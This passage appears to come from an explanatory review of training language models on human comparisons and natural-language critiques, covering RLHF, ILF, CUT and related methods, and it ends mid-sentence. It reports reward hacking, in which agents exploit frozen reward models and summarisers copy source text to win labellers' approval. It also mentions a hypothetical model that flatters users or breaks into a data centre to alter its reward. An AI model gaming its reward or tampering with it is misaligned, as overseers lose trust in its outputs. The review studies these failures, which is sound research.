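In the same experiments, comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds anything rewarding. Judges can only choose among behaviours the agent already shows. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Ibarz and colleagues called preferences an inefficient way to get information from people, at a few hundred bits per hour.

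They also tested whether a learned score could be reused, by freezing the reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In three games the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The loopholes did not persist when judges kept comparing new clips, because the judges could mark down a trick as soon as the agent started using it.

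### Language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers chose the best of four outputs rather than two, to make better use of the time spent reading each prompt. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the model's style. People preferred the new model to the original 88% of the time when the task was to continue a passage of fiction in a positive tone, and 86% of the time when it was to continue one with vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices gave much the same result. The positive model also won 77% of the time against one trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier, so human choices were a better training signal here than the classifier's scores.

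Summarisation went less well, although the preference rates were higher. After 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied most of its sentences straight from the source, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still slightly preferred the text's first three sentences to the model's summary.

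Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. By their own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The second is that copying is quick to verify, so labellers in a hurry may have rewarded it. If so, the 96% mostly measures how well the model learned the labellers' habits. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

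Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this largely by managing the labelling better. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream, trained every labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether labellers agreed with them. They also went back to having labellers compare two summaries at a time. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the Reddit posters had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

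Some of this gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered their win rates by about five points, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

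Developers had judged summaries with automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE matched labellers' judgements about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on those from the comparison-trained model. The learned reward models still matched labellers' judgements 62% of the time on these better summaries. But they had the same weakness as the Atari reward models. A little optimisation against an early version improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until people tended to reject the summaries it scored highest.

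Differences in data collection confound the comparison of 61% with 43%. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons, while the imitation-trained model learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the advantage may therefore come from carefully supervised labelling rather than from the use of comparisons.

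OpenAI then moved from summaries to many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a family of models fine-tuned from GPT-3. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

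This became the best-known result for the method, and developers deciding where to spend money had good reason to consider it. It is weaker evidence for comparisons alone, because it reflects the whole training procedure. InstructGPT was also trained on human-written demonstrations, which GPT-3 was not. The labellers also ranked several outputs at a time, and the trainers split each ranking into pairs. In the same year, Anthropic trained a chat assistant on people's choices between two replies, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness, and published the comparisons.

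### Whether people compare more steadily than they rate

Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues similarly saw in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. These are observations from practice, so the claim needs a more direct test.

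How often people agree is one piece of evidence, but the raw percentages are hard to compare because guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Share of possible agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
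| Researchers with each other (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 60% | 47% |
| Researchers with labellers, on Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Researchers with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Researchers with labellers (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2 | 77% | 54% |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but the labellers' agreement with the researchers almost doubled after Stiennon and colleagues introduced training and supervision. For Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, the reported agreement is 63%, or 26% by the corrected measure. Comparisons can evidently be quite inconsistent, and their consistency depends heavily on the task and on how well the labellers understand it.

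None of these figures includes ratings of the same outputs. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, collected both ratings and preferences. Participants saw pairs of responses to 100 prompts, rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100, and then said which they preferred or declared a tie. Some read the responses and others listened to them. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For text, alpha was 0.23 for ratings and 0.22 for preferences. For audio, it was 0.32 for ratings and 0.16 for preferences.

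By these numbers, comparisons were no more consistent than ratings, and for audio they appear less consistent. The test is imperfect because participants chose a winner only after rating both responses, and alpha values for different kinds of scale are not strictly comparable. Still, the results don't support the idea that people are reliably more consistent when they compare.

### What theory says about comparisons and ratings

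In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked when comparisons would produce a better policy. In a contextual bandit, the learner is given a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, much as a language model is given a prompt and writes one answer. In this paper, the learner works from a fixed set of past judgements.

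The analysis assumes that a rater distorts the true reward but keeps the order right on average. In one example, a rater squares the true reward, so two outputs worth 0.2 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0.04 and 0.01. The better output still rates higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.03. If individual ratings vary by a fixed amount around their averages, telling the two outputs apart takes about eleven times as many ratings, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. The trainer doesn't know what the distortion is, so they can't undo it.

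Ji and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons has a better guarantee than learning from ratings when the ratings are extremely biased. The proof makes the standard assumption that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, without this bias. When the researchers gave comparisons the same bias and uncertainty as ratings, the provable advantage disappeared. They infer from the practical success of preference-based training that people's comparisons probably are less biased. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The dispute therefore depends on how biased people's comparisons and ratings are, and there is little direct evidence on this.

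There is also a statistical argument for pairs that does not depend on how people judge. It applies even when people give ratings, because the trainer can train the reward model on the differences between them. Christiano and colleagues compared training on comparisons with training on scores, using a simulated judge that always answered correctly according to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict directly. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

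Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, explain when such a benefit should appear. They split the average rating of an output into two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Here x is the prompt and a is the output. The function f measures what the trainer cares about, and b is a disturbance that affects every output for the prompt equally. Suppose people rate all summaries of muddled posts lower. Two summaries of a muddled post get 3 and 2, and two equally good summaries of a clear post get 5 and 4. A model that predicts ratings directly has to account for the two-point drop, and if it can't represent what makes a post muddled, it may wrongly attribute the drop to some feature of the summaries. A model that predicts differences only has to predict a gap of 1 in both cases, because b cancels.

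Lee and colleagues prove that when the trainer chooses from a finite set of possible reward models, the guarantee for training on rating differences contains no error from the bias b. For linear models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features, neither method is always better. Subtracting one rating from another removes the bias but can make the estimates noisier. For example, if the outputs for each prompt are very similar, their differences provide little information about how to weight the features. When b is small, using the ratings directly can be better. The paper's experiments, which include real language-model tasks, show the same trade-off.

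These results support pairwise training, but they support asking people for pairwise judgements only indirectly. A trainer who has ratings of several outputs for the same prompt can subtract one rating from another to get the same cancellation, and still has the original ratings.

### The objection that comparisons discard preference strength

Broukhim and colleagues object that binary labels discard the strength of a preference. In their data, when participants who read the responses declared a winner, they had rated the two 42 points apart on average, but half of the gaps were 34 points or less. A binary label would record a 10-point gap and an 80-point gap in the same way.

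The usual reply is that a reward model can estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose one kind of output over another. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings, which estimate a chess player's skill from wins and losses.

Choice frequencies can show how much better one output is than another only if annotators' choices are mixed when the outputs are close. Suppose output A is slightly clearer than B and far more accurate than C. If every annotator notices both differences, A wins every comparison, and the choices contain no evidence that the second gap is larger. How often people choose an output reflects their uncertainty and disagreement as well as how strongly they prefer it.

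Large differences are especially hard to recover, because people make slips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so that even a hopeless clip would win 5% of the time. This assumption barely matters for mild preferences but changes the strong ones considerably:

| How often people choose A | Score gap with no random answers | Score gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
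| 69% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.9 | No upper limit |

The trainer usually can't directly measure how often annotators choose the wrong response by mistake, so the estimated strength of a strong preference depends partly on a guess at that rate.

Defenders of comparisons also reply that asking people how strongly they prefer a response brings back the problem of inconsistent numbers. The ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected give this some support. On their measure of reliability, which also runs from 0 to 1, one person's rating of a text response scored 0.24, and averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the score to 0.74. A single stated strength is therefore noisy, but many of them can still help if the trainer records them. The objection that comparisons leave out strength is strongest where one serious error should outweigh many small improvements, because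 the trainer then needs to know which differences are serious.

### How comparisons became the baseline

One practical reason for later researchers to measure new methods against comparisons was that the data were available. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, along with their evaluation data, and Anthropic's release added conversations. Anyone could test a new training method on the same judgements that others had used, without hiring labellers, and see whether it did better.

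Ziegler and colleagues also published their code for training the reward model and the policy, although the public version worked only with a 124-million-parameter model and with comparisons collected in advance. Stiennon and colleagues released their smaller models and the code to run them. Releasing code and models saves other researchers work and makes the baseline fairer, since a researcher who has to rebuild a rival method from its description may build a poor version and beat it too easily.

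Researchers could also roughly estimate how much a reward model would improve with more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons add about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would require about 512,000 comparisons, or a model between three and four times as large. Such estimates help developers plan a budget, and nobody had comparable ones for critiques.

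The labelling task is also simple to set up. Contractors in the robotics and Atari experiments worked from a description of one or two sentences, and the answer always takes the same form, whatever the subject. Doing the task well is harder. The roughly 65,000 comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours, which is nearly two minutes or more per comparison, in addition to the time researchers spent on training and supervision. Most of the work is reading and judging, and answering with one click doesn't shorten either.

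These are good reasons to use comparisons as a baseline, but they would apply just as well even if another kind of feedback taught models more. They also get stronger over time, because each new study that uses comparisons adds data, tools and results that later studies can use. A rival method therefore has to compete with years of refinement as well as with the signal itself.

The founding experiments show that comparisons can train models that people prefer to the untrained versions, to models trained on ordinary demonstrations and to models trained on automatic scores. None of these experiments trained a model on critiques. Stiennon and colleagues listed some alternatives still to be tried, such as having labellers write better outputs, edit the model's or explain their preferences.

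## The case for natural-language feedback

People usually correct each other's work by pointing out what is wrong and suggesting a change, rather than by choosing between two drafts. Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen, Jon Ander Campos, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and colleagues argue that language models should learn in the same way. Scheurer and colleagues tried this on summaries, and Chen, Scheurer and colleagues tried it on programs in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023). *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a forum post by the researchers, adds an argument about safety.

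The main argument from proponents of natural-language feedback is that a comparison leaves out the reason for the choice. The forum post gives the example of an agent that reached its goal by running to the right. If a judge prefers that attempt, the agent may learn to reach the goal or merely to run right. A critic can say in one sentence which of the two mattered, while more comparisons could show this only if someone thought to collect attempts in which the agent did one without the other.

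The researchers also argue that language suits both people and models, because people have used it to coordinate for thousands of years and language models have learned almost entirely from it. The researchers hope a model corrected in human concepts will generalise in ways closer to what people expect, though neither paper tests this directly.

People can also give natural-language feedback without doing the task themselves. Chen and colleagues expect that describing a bug is often less work than fixing the program, which may require restructuring the code, reading documentation and running tests. Annotators saved little time on short summaries, taking about 183 seconds to write a critique and 196 to write an ideal summary.

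### The safety argument and its critics

The forum post is mainly about difficult tasks, where people can't demonstrate or define the right behaviour. A badly specified goal may produce a capable model that pursues the wrong thing, which the researchers think could be catastrophic. Critiques let people describe what they want in more detail than binary preferences do.

Critiques can address how a model works as well as what it produces. An RLHF policy learns whatever behaviour raises its reward. It might flatter users by repeating their opinions or, in the post's extreme case, break into a data centre to change the reward. A critic could object to a step in the model's reasoning before the model acts on it. The researchers call ILF "process-based" in a looser sense, because critiques shape the texts the model learns to imitate. In the summarisation work, annotators criticised finished summaries,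 so the experiments did not test feedback on intermediate steps.

ILF uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and safety researchers disagree about whether that is safer. The forum post concedes that, because an AI writes the training texts in ILF, a model trained to predict them may start predicting what an AI would write, including a malicious one. The researchers suggest asking for refinements that read as if a person wrote them, and selecting the most human-looking ones.

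They also concede that ILF can't simply replace RLHF. A reward model can score any number of new outputs, but ILF needs a new critique for every output it refines, and good critiques are much harder to collect than comparisons. ILF also doesn't help when the work is too difficult for people to judge, because they can't describe faults they don't notice.

One reader of the post asked whether optimizing hard for the refinement that "best incorporates the feedback" would produce nonsense, as optimizing hard against a reward model does. The worry is reasonable because ILF also selects texts by a model's score. But Scheurer and colleagues chose among only five refinements, which by the best-of-N formula shifts the distribution of refinements by at most 0.8 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. Repeated rounds could shift it further. The same reader suspected that leading models could already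 write the critiques, and objected that better code generation also has dangerous uses.

A reply to another reader corrects the post's safety argument, which had cited research on goal misgeneralisation as if it were about misspecification. Misspecification means that the trainer rewards the wrong thing, whereas in misgeneralisation the reward is right but the model learns a different goal that also fits the training examples. The agent that learns to run to the right is a case of misgeneralisation, and how far ILF prevents such cases depends on what the trained model is shown.

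### ILF step by step

Summary C of the flatmate post can serve as an example.

1. The model writes a summary: "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice and the landlord refuses to take a replacement. Does she still owe rent?"
2. A person writes a critique: "The landlord has agreed to a replacement, so 'refuses' is wrong."
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes several refinements.
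4. A model estimates how well each refinement uses the critique. Scheurer and colleagues put the question in five different wordings and averaged the probability of the answer "Yes".
5. The trainer fine-tunes the original model to produce the top-scoring refinement from the post alone.

The third and fourth steps might give these results (the texts and scores are invented):

| Refinement | Score |
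|---|---|
| "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice. Landlord will accept a replacement. Does she owe rent until I find one?" | 0.9 |
| "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice and the landlord might take a replacement. Does she still owe rent?" | 0.5 |
| "Flatmate is moving out soon and the landlord refuses to take a replacement. Does she still owe rent?" | 0.1 |

The trainer keeps the 0.9 refinement, pairs it with the post and does the same for thousands of other posts. The model fine-tuned on these pairs can then write new summaries for people to criticise, and the cycle repeats.

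Fine-tuning uses neither the original summary nor the critique. The refining model receives the critique that "refuses" is wrong, but the model being fine-tuned receives only a post and a good summary of it. It has to learn from many such pairs that summaries should agree with their posts. This brings back some of the ambiguity that the critique removed, and some risk of misgeneralisation. The model also learns to imitate any faults the annotator didn't mention. The chosen refinement, for example, still omits the lease that runs until August, because the annotator mentioned only the most important fault.

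In the experiment, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the summaries and refinements and did the scoring. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that version, so Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. The human feedback therefore criticised the mistakes of a different model from the one they trained.

The scoring was the weak part. When people ranked the refinements, the model's choice beat a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, while the longest one won 65% of the time. An older method, which picked the refinement whose text was most similar to the critique, did no better than chance.

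Chen and colleagues studied feedback on programs, so they could use unit tests, which automatically check that a program gives the right answers. People criticised the model's programs that failed these tests. One program, for example, was supposed to add every other number in a list but added them all, and the critic recommended stepping through the list two at a time. A second model, trained to make repairs, fixed the programs using the criticism, and the researchers kept only the repairs that passed the tests.

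### From a target distribution to ordinary fine-tuning

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from a description of the ideal model. For a given prompt, it would produce each output y with a probability that rises with its quality R(y):

π*(y) = exp(βR(y)) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β multiplies the reward, so a high β favours the best outputs, whereas a high β in the RLHF objective keeps the policy close to the reference model.

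The trainer wants a policy π with the smallest possible KL divergence from this target:

KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(y) ln π*(y) − Σ π*(y) ln π(y)

Only the second sum depends on π, so the trainer should maximize it. Supervised fine-tuning does this when the training texts are samples from π*, but nobody can sample from π* because that would require knowing the quality of every possible text.

Importance sampling is a standard way round this. The trainer samples from an easier distribution q, called the proposal, and gives each sample a weight of π*(y)/q(y). If q produces some text three times as often as π* would, each copy counts for a third. In ILF, the proposal is the process of drafting, criticising and refining:

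q(y) = Σ π(draft) × p(critique given draft) × π_refine(y given draft and critique)

The sum covers every possible draft and critique. Sampling from q only requires carrying out the steps, but calculating q(y) for a particular refinement is impossible, so the weights are unknown. Scheurer and colleagues get rid of them with three simplifications:

- They treat q(y) as equal for all the sampled refinements. The weights are then proportional to exp(βR(y)), and the trainer rescales them to add up to 1.
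- They replace R(y), the quality of the refinement, with the model's estimate of how well the refinement uses the critique.
- They let β grow without limit. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at β = 1. At β = 10 they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero, and in the limit the best refinement gets all the weight.

The trainer therefore maximises ln π(best refinement), averaged over prompts, which is ordinary fine-tuning. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version that covers both tasks, states this equivalence and adds that critiques simply make good refinements easier to obtain.

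Treating q as constant is a strong assumption. Equally good texts can have very different probabilities, so the assumption doesn't follow from Scheurer and colleagues' claim that good human critiques make all the refinements equally good. Suppose two refinements are equally good and the refining model writes one nine times as often as the other. Correct weights would make the split 50:50. Without them, the trained model learns the 90:10 split, so it picks up the refining model's tendencies along with the corrections. In general, it learns a distribution proportional to q(y)·exp(βR(y)) instead of exp(βR(y)). There is also some tension between assuming that the refinements are equally good and selecting the best one.

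Using the critique to measure a refinement's quality is also a strong assumption. A refinement can fix the fault the critic named and introduce another, and the 56% result suggests that the scores tracked quality only loosely. The 2024 paper justifies the step by conditional independence. The step requires that, given the post and the refinement, the old draft and critique add no information about the refinement's quality, which is plausible. But the paper states the condition the other way round, and taken literally, its version would make a refinement's quality independent of its content. The problem of measuring quality mostly disappears for programs, since tests measure correctness directly.

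As β grows without limit, ILF's target shrinks to the single best output, or to several if they tie. This is in tension with the researchers' claim that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, aims at a diverse range of good outputs. In practice, some diversity survives because the trainer picks the best of only five samples.

### The parallel with RLHF

Scheurer and colleagues also give a second derivation, which presents ILF as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities and updates them on evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had shown in 2022 that RLHF with a KL penalty fits this description. The prior is the reference model, and the evidence is the statement "this output is good", which is more probable for outputs with higher rewards. The updated distribution is:

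posterior(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with β dividing the reward again.

ILF approaches a similar target through expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. In the first, critiques and refinements produce a distribution with more good outputs than the current model has. In the second, the trainer fine-tunes the model on samples from that distribution. This version multiplies the refinement probabilities by the score exp(R(y)/β) from the start, so it doesn't need q to be constant. It does depend on critiques being informative and refinements being better than the drafts, which the researchers argue for informally but don't prove.

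The parallel has limits. RLHF minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the target, and ILF minimises it in the opposite direction. An RLHF policy can do well by sticking to a few good outputs, because it pays mainly for producing bad ones. An ILF policy pays for giving a low probability to any output that is common in the target. The two methods also learn R from different data. The shared formula shows that ILF is a principled procedure of the same general kind, but it can't show which method gives better models. (In the summarisation experiment, ILF alone lost to best-of-64 with a reward model.)

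### Whether models can act on a critique

ILF works only if some model can use a critique to improve an output. Scheurer and colleagues first tested this on a deliberately simple task. Each test sentence contained between one and ten insults, and the instruction named up to three of them to remove. For "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", with "jerk" to be removed, the correct answer was "You are such a nice person and an idiot". The table shows how often the output matched the correct answer exactly.

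| Size of GPT-3 model | Plain version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (size not given) | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

The researchers concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and used those for the rest of their summarisation experiments. But exact matching is a harsh test. In the example, the right answer also drops the commas, so a model that removed the right word but kept a comma would have failed.

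Chen and colleagues found that a smaller model could learn to use critiques to repair programs. They gave a 6.1-billion-parameter model its own incorrect programs, together with critiques. Within ten attempts it repaired 13.8% of them, compared with 4.0% when the critiques belonged to other programs, so it was making some use of the content. After fine-tuning on human repairs for just 44 tasks, it repaired 47%. It did worse when a critique covered several bugs.

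Even the large GPT-3 model often failed to address a critique's main point when refining a summary. Crowd workers judged that it succeeded 50% of the time, or 57% when it also picked the best of five refinements. Without seeing the critique, it addressed the same point 31% of the time.

These results are from 2023, and models have improved a lot since. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. After each attempt, the model was told which requirements it had missed.

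| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The models could make most of the repairs but couldn't tell which ones were needed. When they were told only half of the requirements they had missed, they met those and made little progress on the rest. This is good evidence that naming the fault helps, but it is close to a best case, because the feedback came straight from the marking scheme and few human critics are that complete.

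*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result on questions with one right answer. A critic model that knew the answer, and often the full solution, explained each mistake without giving the answer away. Given up to ten attempts, Claude 3.7 and several Llama models improved quickly and then stalled. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored by using every sound critique. Most of the remaining errors came from models failing to apply clear, accurate feedback, which the researchers could not attribute to overconfidence or unfamiliar subject matter.

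The difference between the two studies probably comes from how much work the critique leaves the model. A model told which requirement it missed often knows what to add, whereas one given a hint about a flawed proof still has to do the proof. Critiques did help in the harder setting, where Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% on AIME, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so that is a difference of eight problems.

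Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, examined the parts of a critique separately. They used a model to insert errors into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, then asked two models to improve the flawed answers with different amounts of help.

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
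|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What was wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each addition helped, which supports the claim that both the fault and the remedy are worth stating. About a third of the benefit came from saying only that something was wrong, which a good/bad label can do without a critique. The full critique improved the stronger model by only nine points, against 32 for the weaker one, because the stronger model found most of the errors on its own. But it eliminated a similar share of the errors each model would otherwise have left, about two thirds for Gemini and slightly less for Qwen.

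Real complaints are messier than critiques matched to planted errors. In real conversations, users' feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. However, an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on these conversations it agreed with human checkers only slightly more often than chance. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

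## Other methods for training on critiques

ILF trains on refinements because a critique gives the model no score to maximise and no example answer to imitate. Other methods use the critique more directly, but the finished model still has to work without one, because someone who asks for a summary of the flatmate post wants a good summary on the first attempt.

An obvious approach is to reward both the model's first attempt and a second attempt made after it sees a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this improved second attempts, but on most tasks first attempts were about as good as after ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. The objective does not require the model to apply a critique before seeing it. The methods below all try to teach the model to apply what critiques teach in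 its first attempt.

### Predicting the critique

In forward prediction, the model learns to write the critique itself. The idea comes from research on dialogue systems in 2016, and Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, adapt it to language models with this loss:

loss = −average ln p(output token | prompt) − average ln p(critique token | prompt, output)

Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the same text. For summary C, the second term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to "The landlord has agreed to a replacement, so 'refuses' is wrong", given the post and the summary. To predict this critique well, the model has to detect that the summary contradicts the post.

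Xu and colleagues object that learning to judge outputs doesn't necessarily improve them, because the model writes the output before the critique. It could learn to recognise a mistake and still keep making it. In this version of the loss, the first term even trains the model to write summary C, including its error.

RLTF-FM, which Song and colleagues introduced in February 2026, avoids the second problem. (RLTF stands for reinforcement learning from text feedback, and FM for feedback modelling.) It treats the output as fixed, trains the model only on the critique's tokens, and leaves the improvement of outputs to reinforcement learning. The trainer maximises:

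expected reward over both attempts − λ × critique-prediction loss

The number λ sets the weight given to critique prediction. The same network predicts critiques and writes, so learning to predict critiques can give it internal features that also help it write.

Critique prediction should help most when the model rarely succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 earns a reward, the trainer needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate even one component of the direction in which to adjust the network. Song and colleagues also prove that the few successes may carry information about only a few of the features that matter. But every failed attempt comes with a critique, so critique prediction provides a signal from the start. The proof explains why the method could work, though it covers only a simplified model early in training and assumes that the critiques are varied enough to cover the missing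 features. In the experiments, the method beat reinforcement learning on rewards alone.

A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own drafts without outside feedback. The gains from this levelled off after a few rounds.

### Putting the critique before the output

Hindsight conditioning reverses the order. The model reads the prompt and the critique, then learns to produce the output that the critique describes:

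loss = −average ln p(output token | prompt, critique)

Early versions converted scalar rewards into short verbal instructions, while Xu and colleagues use full critiques. The model would learn to write summary C after reading the post and the complaint about "refuses", and summary A after reading the post and some praise. A user of the trained model then adds praise to the prompt, hoping to get an output that deserves it. Unlike ILF, this method can train the model on bad outputs without anyone rewriting them.

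Bad outputs are still training targets, and Xu and colleagues warn that this makes the model more likely to produce them. The same network writes with and without a critique, so a model that makes little use of the critique is learning to imitate summary C.

### Penalising the faulty tokens

Xu and colleagues designed contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) to learn from bad outputs without imitating their faults. It looks for the tokens that the critique is about, in four steps:

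1. The trainer puts the true critique in the prompt, and the model computes the probability of each token in the criticised output.
2. The trainer replaces the critique with false praise, such as "This summary is accurate", and the model computes the probabilities again.
3. The trainer flags every token whose probability under the true critique is more than λ times its probability under the false praise.
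4. Training makes the flagged tokens less probable and the other tokens more probable.

The method relies on the model treating the critique as a description of the response that follows. In one example from the paper, the response contains a small error, an "a" in the wrong case. The model gives that "a" a much higher probability when the prompt includes the true critique, because the critique describes a response with that error.

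For summary C, the calculation might look like this, with invented probabilities and λ = 1.1:

| Token | With the true critique | With false praise | First probability minus 1.1 × second | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "landlord" | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.07 | No |
| "refuses" | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.38 | Yes |
| "replacement" | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.06 | No |

A higher λ flags fewer tokens, which reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. The loss for each flagged token is:

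−α × p(token | prompt, true critique)^γ × ln(1 − p(token | prompt))

The trainer chooses α and γ. The last factor is the unlikelihood penalty. If the model gives "refuses" a probability of 0.4 without any critique, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.51, and it falls to 0.11 when the probability drops to 0.1. The middle factor makes the penalty larger for tokens that fit the critique closely.

CUT adds a second loss, which trains the model to write good outputs from the prompt alone and bad outputs only when it is also given their critiques. For the bad outputs, this is the same as hindsight conditioning. The second loss requires the trainer to know which outputs are bad. Trained on only 1,317 judged outputs, CUT beat forward prediction, hindsight conditioning and two versions of ILF in the paper's tests of instruction-following.

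This method can't easily handle some faults. Penalising "refuses" doesn't teach the model to write "will accept" instead. If the critique is that summary B leaves out the question about the rent, B contains no wrong token to flag. And because CUT trains the model to imitate every token it hasn't flagged, the model also learns any faults that the critique didn't mention.

### Learning from second attempts

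In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model, which is usually larger. In self-distillation, the two are the same model, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt, such as a critique. Researchers call this information privileged because the student's prompt doesn't include it.

Song and colleagues use this approach in RLTF-SD. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and makes a second attempt. The trainer then adjusts the probability of that second attempt *given the original prompt*, as though the model had written it without help. As in PPO, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on the advantage:

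advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

The trainer makes several pairs of attempts for each prompt. If the trainer dropped the subtracted average, or *baseline*, and gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the method would reduce to fine-tuning on the correct second attempts, much like ILF. The model would learn nothing from failed second attempts. Song and colleagues also tested that version, and it did worse.

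Subtracting the average reward of the *second* attempts, which is more usual, fails when critiques work well. Suppose second attempts succeed 95% of the time, and the trainer collects eight for each prompt. All eight will succeed for about 66% of prompts. Each reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its corrected answers, even if it almost always fails without help. If one of the eight first attempts succeeded, the first-attempt baseline is 0.125, so each correct second attempt has an advantage of 0.875. With this baseline, the advantages are all zero only when the first attempts all succeed too.

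Song and colleagues considered a third option, which subtracts the reward of each first attempt from the reward of the second attempt that revises it. They argue that this would usually be noisier. It would also ignore any pair in which both attempts succeed, although the second may still be a useful example.

There is also a mismatch between how the model writes second attempts and how the trainer uses them. The model writes them with a critique in the prompt, but the trainer wants to improve what it writes without one. Importance weights would correct for this, by multiplying each second attempt's contribution by:

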